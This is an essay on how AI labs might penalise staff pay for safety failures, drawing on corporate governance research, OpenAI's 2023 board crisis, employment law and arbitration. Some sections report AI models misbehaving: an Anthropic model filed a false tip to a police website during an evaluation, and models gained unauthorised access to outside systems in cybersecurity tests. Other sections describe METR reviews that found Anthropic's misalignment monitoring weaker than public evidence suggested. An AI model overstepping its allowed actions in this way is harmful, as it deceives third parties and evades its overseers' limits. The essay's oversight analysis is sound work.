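A board that adopts a clawback policy may not use it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Babenko, Bennett, Bizjak and Coles, who read the proxy statements of 242 companies that had corrected their accounts after adopting a clawback. Only three reported recovering any pay. That is very few, even though some of the corrections may not have affected anyone's bonus and a company could have recovered money without reporting it.

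One reason is that the policies required so little. Fried and Shilon found in 2011 that the overwhelming majority let directors decline to recover excess pay, even when the directors had concluded that an executive committed misconduct. Only 5% required recovery regardless of misconduct. These figures don't separate boards that the chief executive influenced from other boards, so they can't show that appointments caused the inaction. But they suggest that a lab should worry about a deciding body that never uses its power, as well as one that uses it unfairly.

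### Risk officers inside banks

Research on banks somewhat supports relying on insiders, provided they have enough standing. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive and among its best-paid staff.

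Banks with high scores in 2006, before the financial crisis, had a lower risk of severe losses in 2007 and 2008. The version Ellul and Yerramilli published in 2013 covers 1995 to 2010 and finds a similar pattern. During the crisis, the high-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better shareholder returns.

A cautious bank might both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would explain less of the bank's lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by following the same banks over time and controlling for other features of their governance. Their approach makes this explanation less likely, but it is less convincing than the random assignment in Gujarat.

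The study is more relevant to preventing safety failures than to punishing them. A risk officer can stop a bad loan before the bank makes it, and a safety chief with similar standing might have stopped the launch before anyone had to discuss the engineer's shares. But a bank's risk officer has that standing partly because they belong to the senior management team, and that would make it harder for them to rule that the chief executive should lose pay.

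### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The studies of boards and banks cover directors and officers who had limited freedom to act. But in November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal authority over the chief executive, Sam Altman, and neither investors nor staff could remove them. They dismissed Altman on 17 November. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of those who had voted to remove him left the board.

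Much of what outsiders know about the dismissal comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, OpenAI's former chief scientist testified that he had spent at least a year considering whether to propose Altman's removal. He had waited until a series of departures left a board on which most members were "not obviously friendly with Sam."

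Sutskever, who was also a director, sent a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, after they asked him for evidence. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

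When the four directors dismissed Altman, they said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them and gave little further explanation. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as board chairman, and Brockman resigned as president.

South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that by Monday 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed the letter too. Several investment firms, including Thrive Capital, were also trying to bring Altman back. On 21 November the directors gave in. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

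#### What employees and investors had at stake

The dismissal came while employees were preparing to sell some of their shares in a purchase led by Thrive that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to close to sellers in early December and that the money had not yet arrived. Three former employees who had planned to sell told Clark, Holmes and Victor (*OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*) that, by the Saturday after the dismissal, they expected the sale to fall through or go ahead at a lower price.

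An employee who had been about to receive, say, $2 million therefore had an obvious reason to want Altman back. The investors had one too, and Fortune understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the employees' letter. The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), citing Business Insider, said that staff had little enthusiasm for joining Microsoft, partly because they might lose money.

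But employees also had reasons other than money to oppose Altman's removal. Many admired him, and the board had given them almost no reason to accept its decision. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares when he changed his mind. In court in 2026 he said he hadn't wanted OpenAI to be destroyed, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nobody can now tell how much the employees were moved by loyalty, confusion or financial interest, since all three would have led them to oppose the removal.

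#### What the outside review found

In December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of their findings, but not a full report.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. According to the Daily Journal, Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that WilmerHale had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith.

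The review had its own possible conflict of interest, because Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. A finding that the old directors were right to dismiss him would have called that deal into question. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, and some of the findings favoured the old board. Without the full evidence, outsiders have to take the summary largely on trust.

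#### Weak structure or poor execution

Some people see the crisis as proof that OpenAI's structure was weak. McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she became a director in 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra. The structure gave the directors control of the company but no power to make staff or investors stay. Once nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the directors could have kept their legal authority but would have had very little left to govern. On this reading, the outcome would have been much the same however carefully they had acted.

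Others blame how the directors carried out the dismissal. In court, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "amateur city." Nadella had an interest in saying so, because the directors had upset a company in which Microsoft had invested billions. But Sutskever's testimony supports much of the criticism. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. His memo relied heavily on what Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had told him, and he did not check some of its claims with the people involved. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to them, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He also hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal.

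The two readings differ on whether a thorough inquiry, with published reasons, would have persuaded enough of the staff to stay, and there is no way to test this now. But the weaknesses in structure seem to have caused some of the mistakes in execution. Sutskever waited for a friendlier board and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman could stop the process. That secrecy made it harder to question witnesses or prepare the staff. If OpenAI had had an established procedure for complaints about its chief executive, and its directors had felt secure enough to use it openly, they would have had less reason to hurry.

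The crisis is an imperfect guide to pay penalties, because losing Altman put the share sale and perhaps the company at risk, while a chief executive who loses part of an annual bonus can stay in the job. Microsoft's board cut Nadella's bonus in 2024 without a revolt, although he had asked for the cut. If a chief executive instead refused a penalty and threatened to resign, staff and investors would have the same reasons to press for a reversal as they had in 2023. That would be true even if leadership could not appoint, pay or remove anyone on the deciding body.

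A lab could reduce that danger by agreeing the procedure with staff before any case arose, and by publishing its reasons alongside any penalty against a senior executive. It could also avoid announcing such a penalty during a private share sale. A stock-market listing helps somewhat. Once Anthropic's employees can sell on the open market, no single buyer can delay their money until a chief executive gets what he wants, though they would all still lose money if the share price fell.

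## Whether the deciding body can see and understand what went wrong

A deciding body that leadership can't appoint, pay or remove may also know little about the lab. Some people accept this because directors and lawyers regularly learn what they need for a case. Others expect outsiders to miss things that any engineer would notice, or to depend on insiders to explain them.

A deciding body needs access to the evidence and the skill to interpret it. In the launch-date case, a retired judge who had read every message might not know whether the skipped test was important. A machine-learning researcher would probably know, but couldn't tell who had dropped the test without seeing the manager's messages. A lab can hire skilled people fairly easily, but access is harder to get because it usually depends on what the lab agrees to hand over.

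### What METR saw at Anthropic

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its makers didn't intend. One of the report's eight main claims was that the company would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knew about, and an appendix described how it monitored models inside the company.

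Three METR staff members reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied only on the internal version, which includes material that Anthropic left out of the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

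Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that the public version did not, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader with only the public version could reasonably have rated the monitoring more highly.

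In a pay-penalty case, that change of view could matter more than the overall verdict on risk. Suppose a model did harm, nobody noticed for weeks, and a lab proposed to penalize the employee on duty. A panel that believed the monitoring was good might conclude that the employee had missed an obvious alert. If the panel had seen examples of the monitoring failing, it would be more likely to ask who knew about the weakness and why nobody had fixed it.

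### Whether more access changes the verdict

In May 2026, METR (2026) also published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. This section covers the risk that AI systems take over the work of developing AI and speed it up dangerously. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of its own tests.

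For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR therefore reached the same overall verdict each time, and extra evidence mainly changed its view of particular points. The reviews covered different models and risks, so they aren't a controlled test of how access affects a review. The October review gives the clearest comparison, because the same people could weigh the internal examples against the public evidence. It suggests that skilled outsiders can misjudge how well a safeguard works if the company chooses what they see. That is a good reason to give the deciding body the underlying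 records, since a penalty case usually depends on such details.

But more access doesn't always settle an argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. A penalty panel might face the same problems and have good reasons for its ruling that it couldn't explain to the rest of the staff.

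METR's May review shows why skill matters too. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey. It also knew from its own earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A careful director might have caught the miscount but probably wouldn't have known about the research.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

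On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records list the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

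Anthropic described this kind of behaviour, along with three others, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Nobody is known to have proposed a pay penalty. If someone did, the deciding body would have to consider the choices of quite a few people:

- whoever wrote the task, and could have told the model not to submit forms
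- whoever set up the random selection of pages, and could have excluded police sites
- anyone who approved the use of live websites instead of copies
- the researchers who trained the model
- the people responsible for monitoring such runs, and the managers who decided how much monitoring to pay for
- whoever decided when to tell the police

One person may have done several of these jobs. Some may have been assigned to no one, and the deciding body would then have to ask who was responsible for assigning them.

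Anthropic's own explanation doesn't settle who was at fault. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company thought some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. But it added that people give models vague tasks every day. A panel could use the first point to blame whoever wrote the tasks, or the second to blame the training of a model that couldn't handle an ordinary vague instruction.

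To choose between these explanations, the panel would need the exact wording of the task and any earlier drafts, the list of selected pages, the network settings, the record of who approved them, and the full transcript of what the model did. Monitoring logs would show whether the system raised an alert and who received it. Messages from the following weeks would show when someone at Anthropic first understood what had happened, and whether the delay came from slow detection or slow reporting. Even a very skilled outsider couldn't decide the matter from the public account, because Anthropic's report gave less detail about the cases than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

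The panel would also have to work out what each person knew on 18 July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. After that, giving a model live internet access would have looked much riskier to anyone at the company. Some staff may have known about those incidents earlier.

People find it hard to ignore how things turned out when they judge a past decision. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. They told other participants that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, and more than half of this group judged the city negligent. Records made before a failure partly remedy this because they show what the risk looked like at the time.

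### When the lab can't find its own records

Even a lab that wants to hand over everything may not know what it has. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into real systems during tests, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

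Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The missing transcripts came to light because an outsider was due to receive records. This is a good reason to let an investigator ask for specific material instead of accepting a file the lab has prepared. But no investigator could read everything. At a minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. The investigator would have to rely on an AI model to search them, quite possibly one made by the lab under investigation.

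An outside expert could repeat part of the search with another company's model and read a random sample of the transcripts that the lab's search excluded. This would hardly be necessary in the launch-date case, since a lawyer could read every message between the engineer and the manager from those few weeks.

### Whether directors need technical expertise

Research on company boards suggests that directors oversee management better when they know the subject. In 2005 the economists Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 American companies that had corrected their published earnings with 159 similar companies that had not. Corrections were less common where an independent director with financial expertise sat on the board or its audit committee. The independence of the board and the audit committee alone made no clear difference.

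In a 2015 study, Cong Wang, Fei Xie and Min Zhu found that chief executives received less excess pay when more of the independent directors on the pay committee had experience in the company's industry. Boards with more independent directors who had this experience were also more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

But experts don't always make a board more cautious. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in 2014 that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. These directors may have understood the risks and thought them worth taking for shareholders. A director from the AI industry might excuse a skipped test because every company they had worked for skipped tests before a launch.

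All three studies have limits as a guide to pay penalties. Well-run companies may find it easier to recruit experts, which would explain some of the benefit. The studies also compared whole companies, and none observed directors deciding whether one employee was at fault. Still, they are a reason to put at least one person on the deciding body who can recognise a bad technical argument, preferably alongside others who don't share the industry's habits.

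People without that knowledge may not realise how much they are missing. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges in 2001 about the tests that courts use to screen scientific evidence. Most approved of judges doing this screening, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of two of the main criteria, whether a theory can be proved false and how often a method gives wrong answers.

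### Experts who sit with a court

Courts have long had ways to help judges with technical questions. In ship-collision cases, judges of England's Admiralty Court can sit with nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise on what a competent officer would have done. The judge decides who was at fault. Asking what a careful engineer would have done about the launch date is quite similar to the question the assessors address.

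For many years, the two sides often didn't learn what the assessors had told the judge until the judgment came out, if at all. In 2004, in a case about a collision between the *Bow Spring* and the *Manzanillo II*, the Court of Appeal held that fairness required giving both sides a chance to comment on the advice. A lab's panel could do the same by putting written questions to an expert and sharing the answers with everyone whose pay was at stake.

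Germany's Federal Patent Court goes further and gives experts a vote. When someone sues to have a patent declared invalid, three of the five judges have technical training. This makes it harder for either side to mislead the court, but a voting expert can sway colleagues in private, where the parties can't reply. An AI lab would find this arrangement hard to copy, because many of the people qualified to vote would have friends or former colleagues at the lab. An adviser with the same ties would do less damage, as long as the panel disclosed the advice.

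There is little direct evidence that either arrangement makes rulings more accurate, because nobody has an independent record of who was to blame. But in most penalty cases, a lay panel would need an expert only for the technical questions, such as whether the engineer's test would have caught the fault.

### Who chooses the expert

If leadership chooses the expert, it can influence the ruling without controlling the panel. In a 2013 study, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All of them received the same case files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores.

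The results probably understate the problem, because the researchers hadn't picked experts for their views. A lab could consult five experts and present only the one who thought the engineer had been reckless. It could also ask a fair-minded expert too narrow a question, just as it could limit what an investigator looks into.

The panel should therefore choose the expert and write the questions itself, after hearing suggestions from the engineer and the manager. It could draw the expert's name at random from an agreed list, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors.

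Requiring experts to show their evidence would also help. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their judgments as they can. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Cotra worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in and so has an interest in how people judge evaluators, but publishing the evidence would make that work easier to criticise.

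A penalty panel couldn't publish all the evidence, because some of it would be private messages and trade secrets. But the panel could give the expert's data and methods to a second expert under a confidentiality agreement. If the two experts disagreed about whether the test would have caught the fault, the panel would at least know that the $1 million depended on a disputed technical judgment.

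## The accused employee's right to a hearing and an appeal

If experts disagree about whether the missing test would have caught the fault, the engineer in the launch-date case can use that disagreement in their defence, but only if they can read the experts' reports and reply to them. Some people think an independent deciding body is enough protection for staff on its own, but others point out that a body can be free of the chief executive's influence and still treat the engineer unfairly.

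### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit paperwork, which Vox exposed in May 2024, shows how a company can use its power over pay to keep people quiet. At the time, OpenAI paid staff partly in units that gave them a share of its profits. Anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, but this one also contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Willison (2024) quotes Vox's report that this promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who signed and later broke the promise could also lose their units.

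OpenAI had nearly all the discretion over departing employees' equity. The documents let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, and it decided who could join its tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff could sell their units for cash. When one departing employee refused to sign the exit papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he might be unable to sell them. In at least two cases the papers expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to get legal advice. Because OpenAI kept the ownership records, it could have cancelled vested pay as easily as unvested pay, without suing anybody.

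Most departing employees signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman apologized and said he had not known about the clause. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then described leaked documents that Altman and other senior executives had signed. The signatures show that the power came from the company's top executives, though they don't prove that Altman had read the clause.

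On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports one exception, for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI still controlled who could sell their units then.

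OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units. If that is true, the threat alone was enough to make most people sign, and an auditor who counted cancellations would have found nothing wrong. A malus clause that covered "conduct harmful to safety" could have the same effect, since an employee might reasonably fear that talking to a journalist would count. A lab could reduce this fear by listing the failures that can lead to a penalty and stating that criticism is never one of them.

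### What a fair process includes

The American judge Henry Friendly set out the elements of a fair hearing in a 1975 article, "Some Kind of Hearing", roughly in order of importance. He put an unbiased tribunal first, followed by notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. He was writing about government agencies, but most of his list suits a private company. In the launch-date case, a fair process would have these elements:

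- Notice. The lab tells the engineer which test was missing, which rule required it and how much pay is at stake, and allows enough time to find a lawyer. Seven days is too short.
- Sight of the evidence. The engineer can read the logs, the messages and the experts' reports, including anything that points to somebody else.
- A chance to reply. The engineer can produce the manager's message about the launch date and, if they disagree about a conversation, have someone question the manager.
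- An unbiased ruling with reasons. Nobody who set the schedule or approved the release takes part, and the ruling explains why the engineer's defence failed.
- A proportionate amount. The deciding body compares the 25% with what the manager lost and with what other people lost for similar lapses.
- An appeal. Someone who had no part in the first decision can lower the penalty or cancel it.

An independent deciding body provides at most one of these elements, and it can have its own biases. A regulator may want to make an example of somebody, and an expert who has spent years warning about AI disasters may find it hard to excuse a skipped test.

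An unbiased body can still reach a biased result if it relies on a biased accuser. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors who resented a technician's service in the army reserve accused him of breaking a work rule. A personnel executive who did not share their hostility read his file and dismissed him. The US Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable, because the supervisors had meant to get him dismissed and their accusation had helped cause the dismissal. Directors could make the same mistake if a hostile manager supplied the case against the engineer and they never heard the engineer's side.

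Letting the accused see the evidence can conflict with protecting the person who reported the failure. Anthropic, for example, accepts anonymous reports of breaches of its safety policy. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that authorities keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, but an accused engineer on a team of six could probably guess who had filed a detailed report. The deciding body can often avoid the problem by treating the report as a tip and relying on the logs and messages it leads to. If the case rests on the whistleblower's word alone, the body would have to name the whistleblower or drop the charge.

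### What California law provides

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the law protects wages already paid far better than unvested shares.

The leading case on unvested shares is the Supreme Court of California's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company shares at a 25% discount. The shares would vest after two years. If he resigned or the company dismissed him for cause before then, he would lose both the shares and the pay he had given up for them. He resigned in March 1996, lost 82 shares, and sued for himself and other former employees.

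California requires employers to pay all earned wages promptly when someone leaves. The court agreed that the restricted shares were wages but held that Schachter had not earned full ownership of them. An employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, and Schachter had not stayed the required two years, so the company owed him nothing.

A lab could apply the same reasoning to safety by making compliance with its testing rules a condition of vesting, then argue that the engineer never earned the $1 million. But Schachter's loss followed from his undisputed decision to resign, whereas the engineer's would depend on a contested finding of fault, and the case doesn't settle how a lab must make one. The court also noted official guidance that someone dismissed without valid cause before completing the terms of a bonus may be entitled to a proportionate share of it.

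Clawback from wages is much harder. The California Labor Code's *Section 221* (2024) bars an employer from taking back any part of the wages it has paid an employee. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Deductions* explains that an employer can't deduct losses caused by simple negligence, because they are a cost of doing business. A state regulation appears to allow deductions for dishonesty, wilful acts and gross negligence, but the department warns that even these may be unlawful and that an accusation alone is not enough. A lab would call the engineer's act wilful because they dropped the test on purpose, but the engineer could answer that they were following an order and never intended any harm.

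State law permits deductions that another law requires, so a clawback under the SEC's rule for accounting errors has a stronger legal basis than a voluntary clawback for safety failures.

Vested shares fall somewhere between the two. In *Schachter* the court treated restricted shares as wages, but *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent decision, *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, which held that stock options are not wages. A lab that tried to reclaim vested equity could therefore face a long argument over what kind it was.

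An employee can challenge a wage deduction before the state's Labor Commissioner, where witnesses testify under oath. Either side can then appeal to a court, which hears the case from the start. An employee whose lab took $5,000 out of their salary would therefore have a free hearing and a full appeal, but an engineer who lost $1 million of unvested shares might have only the rights in the share plan.

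California courts expect some procedure from an employer that has promised to dismiss people only for good cause. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), an insurance broker had dismissed an executive over harassment allegations that he denied. The state's supreme court said the jury should decide whether the employer had reached an honest, reasoned conclusion after an appropriate investigation, not whether the harassment had happened. An appropriate investigation included notice of the allegation and a chance to respond. Many American employees have no such promise, but a lab could give its staff similar protection by writing a good-cause standard into its malus clause.

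### What British law provides

British courts have gone further in reviewing how employers use discretion over pay. Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared in the North Atlantic in May 2009. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had probably killed himself and refused to pay his widow about $230,000.

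In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two for the widow of an employee, after BP refused her a death benefit because it had concluded that he killed himself. Lady Hale observed that an employer making such a decision has a conflict of interest, since the decision affects the rights of both sides. The majority held that the employer must therefore decide rationally, by considering what is relevant, ignoring what isn't, and reaching a conclusion that a reasonable employer could reach. Because suicide is inherently unlikely, BP needed cogent evidence of it. BP had also relied on an internal report written to improve safety on its ships, not to decide whether the widow should be paid. An AI lab that based a pay penalty on a technical review of an incident could make the same error.

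The ruling could help an engineer at Google DeepMind in London if English law governs the award. But it doesn't guarantee a hearing, and a judge can't overturn a penalty just because they would have decided differently. Under the official Acas code on workplace discipline, employers should inform the employee of the problem, hold a meeting and offer an appeal. If an employer unreasonably ignores the code, an employment tribunal can raise compensation by up to 25%.

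### Private arbitration

Many American employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated in 2018 that more than half of non-union private-sector employees had to do so. The arbitrator hears both sides and makes a binding decision. Courts rarely overturn that decision, even if the arbitrator got the law or the facts wrong.

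The contract usually names an arbitration provider, such as the American Arbitration Association. Often the provider sends both sides a list of arbitrators, each side strikes the names it objects to and ranks the rest, and the provider appoints the remaining candidate with the best combined ranking. The employer normally pays the fees. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), California's supreme court ruled that arbitration of certain employment rights must provide a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence and a written decision, and that the employee can't be required to pay costs that a court wouldn't charge.

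Both sides have an equal say over the list, but the lab knows more about the candidates. A lab that has been through ten arbitrations will know how several of them tend to rule, while the engineer will probably never have met any of them. An arbitrator who hopes for more work also has more to gain from pleasing the lab than the engineer.

In a 2011 study, Colvin examined 3,945 employment cases handled by the American Arbitration Association. Employees won 21.4% of the cases that ended in an award, a lower rate than studies of court trials had found. They won less often and received less money against employers with several cases, and did worse still when the arbitrator had already handled a case involving that employer. Large employers may have better lawyers and settle their weakest cases early, which would explain part of the pattern. It is also consistent with arbitrators favoring employers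 who could bring them repeat business, which is another reason to assign arbitrators at random.

Arbitration was at least fairly quick and cheap. Cases decided after a hearing took just under a year on average, and the arbitrator's fees came to about $11,000. But more than 80% of the employees earned less than $100,000, so a $1 million dispute involving a technical question about an AI model would probably take longer and cost more.

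Private arbitration helps a lab protect its secrets and may spare the engineer some embarrassment, but it also hides patterns. If a lab penalized engineers over six launches and never penalized a manager, six separate arbitrators might each see one plausible case. Publishing anonymous summaries of the rulings would let staff notice the pattern.

### When a penalty hides retaliation

A pay penalty could be a convenient way to retaliate, because most people who do complicated work have broken a rule at some point. Suppose the engineer complained to a director about the launch schedule in March, and a manager proposed the forfeiture in April. The engineer did drop the test, so the charge would be true. But if three colleagues had dropped similar tests and lost nothing, that would be evidence of retaliation, and the engineer couldn't show it without seeing how the lab had treated them.

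Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar difficulty at OpenAI, which dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right in this case or in the dismissals of three safety researchers that autumn.

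The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier labs. The section forbids employers to retaliate against people who report a violation of the law to the government or inside the company. It doesn't protect people who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

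California's SB 53 partly filled that gap in January 2026. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk, which Ganz and Koch describe as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53. The law requires labs to follow their published safety frameworks, so a report that a lab had dropped a promised test could qualify.

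But these protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. A product engineer who noticed the missing test might have to rely on section 1102.5. Safety researchers face a different problem under some state laws, where an employer can argue that raising concerns was part of their job and so was not whistleblowing.

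Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give federal protection to people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger involves far fewer than 50 deaths. The bill has been before Congress since May 2025, and in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

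Under the bill, an employee would have to show only that their report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against them. An employee who won could get their job back and double their lost pay. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want two changes that bear on pay penalties. They would remove wording that protects a warning about a danger only if the company failed to respond appropriately, because almost any response would give the company a defence. They also want the bill to mention equity, since courts have not settled whether lost pay includes unvested shares. According to self-reported figures, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity, so a remedy limited to cash could leave about half the loss uncompensated.

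California law presumes retaliation in some cases if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. A careful penalty process could easily take longer than that, so a lab could avoid the presumption by being slow. A share plan could prevent this by counting the 90 days to the date the lab froze the shares instead of the date of the ruling.

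These laws could also help someone who was at fault. An engineer who expected a penalty might report the manager first and then call any forfeiture retaliation. Ganz and Koch think the law should protect a report whatever its motive, because employers often attack a whistleblower's motives to defeat a valid claim. Under the standard they recommend, the employer could still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report.

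A ruling by an independent body would be strong evidence of that kind, but only if the body had looked for retaliation. It should ask who first proposed the penalty, whether the accused had recently raised a concern, and what happened to others who did the same thing.

The federal bill would also stop employers from forcing retaliation claims into arbitration under an agreement signed before the dispute. If the engineer's share plan required arbitration for all other claims, an arbitrator might rule on the $1 million while a court considered whether the penalty was retaliation, with both examining the same messages.

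### Whether a fair hearing makes a loss easier to accept

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people react to bad decisions and have generally found that the procedure matters as well as the result. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples in 1996 and found that fair procedure mattered most to people when the outcome was bad for them.

In a study published in 2000, Allan Lind, Jerald Greenberg and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 people who had recently been fired or laid off. Of those who thought the process had been very fair, 1% sued for wrongful termination, compared with 17% of those who thought it very unfair. People with a strong legal claim may have remembered the process as worse, so the gap probably overstates how much a fairer process would reduce lawsuits.

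In 2001, Jason Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies of fairness at work. The perceived fairness of a procedure correlated at about 0.48 with people's satisfaction with the outcome and at about 0.61 with their trust in the organisation. The perceived fairness of the outcome correlated more strongly with satisfaction, at about 0.61. On these figures, a hearing would improve the engineer's trust in the lab more than their feelings about losing $1 million.

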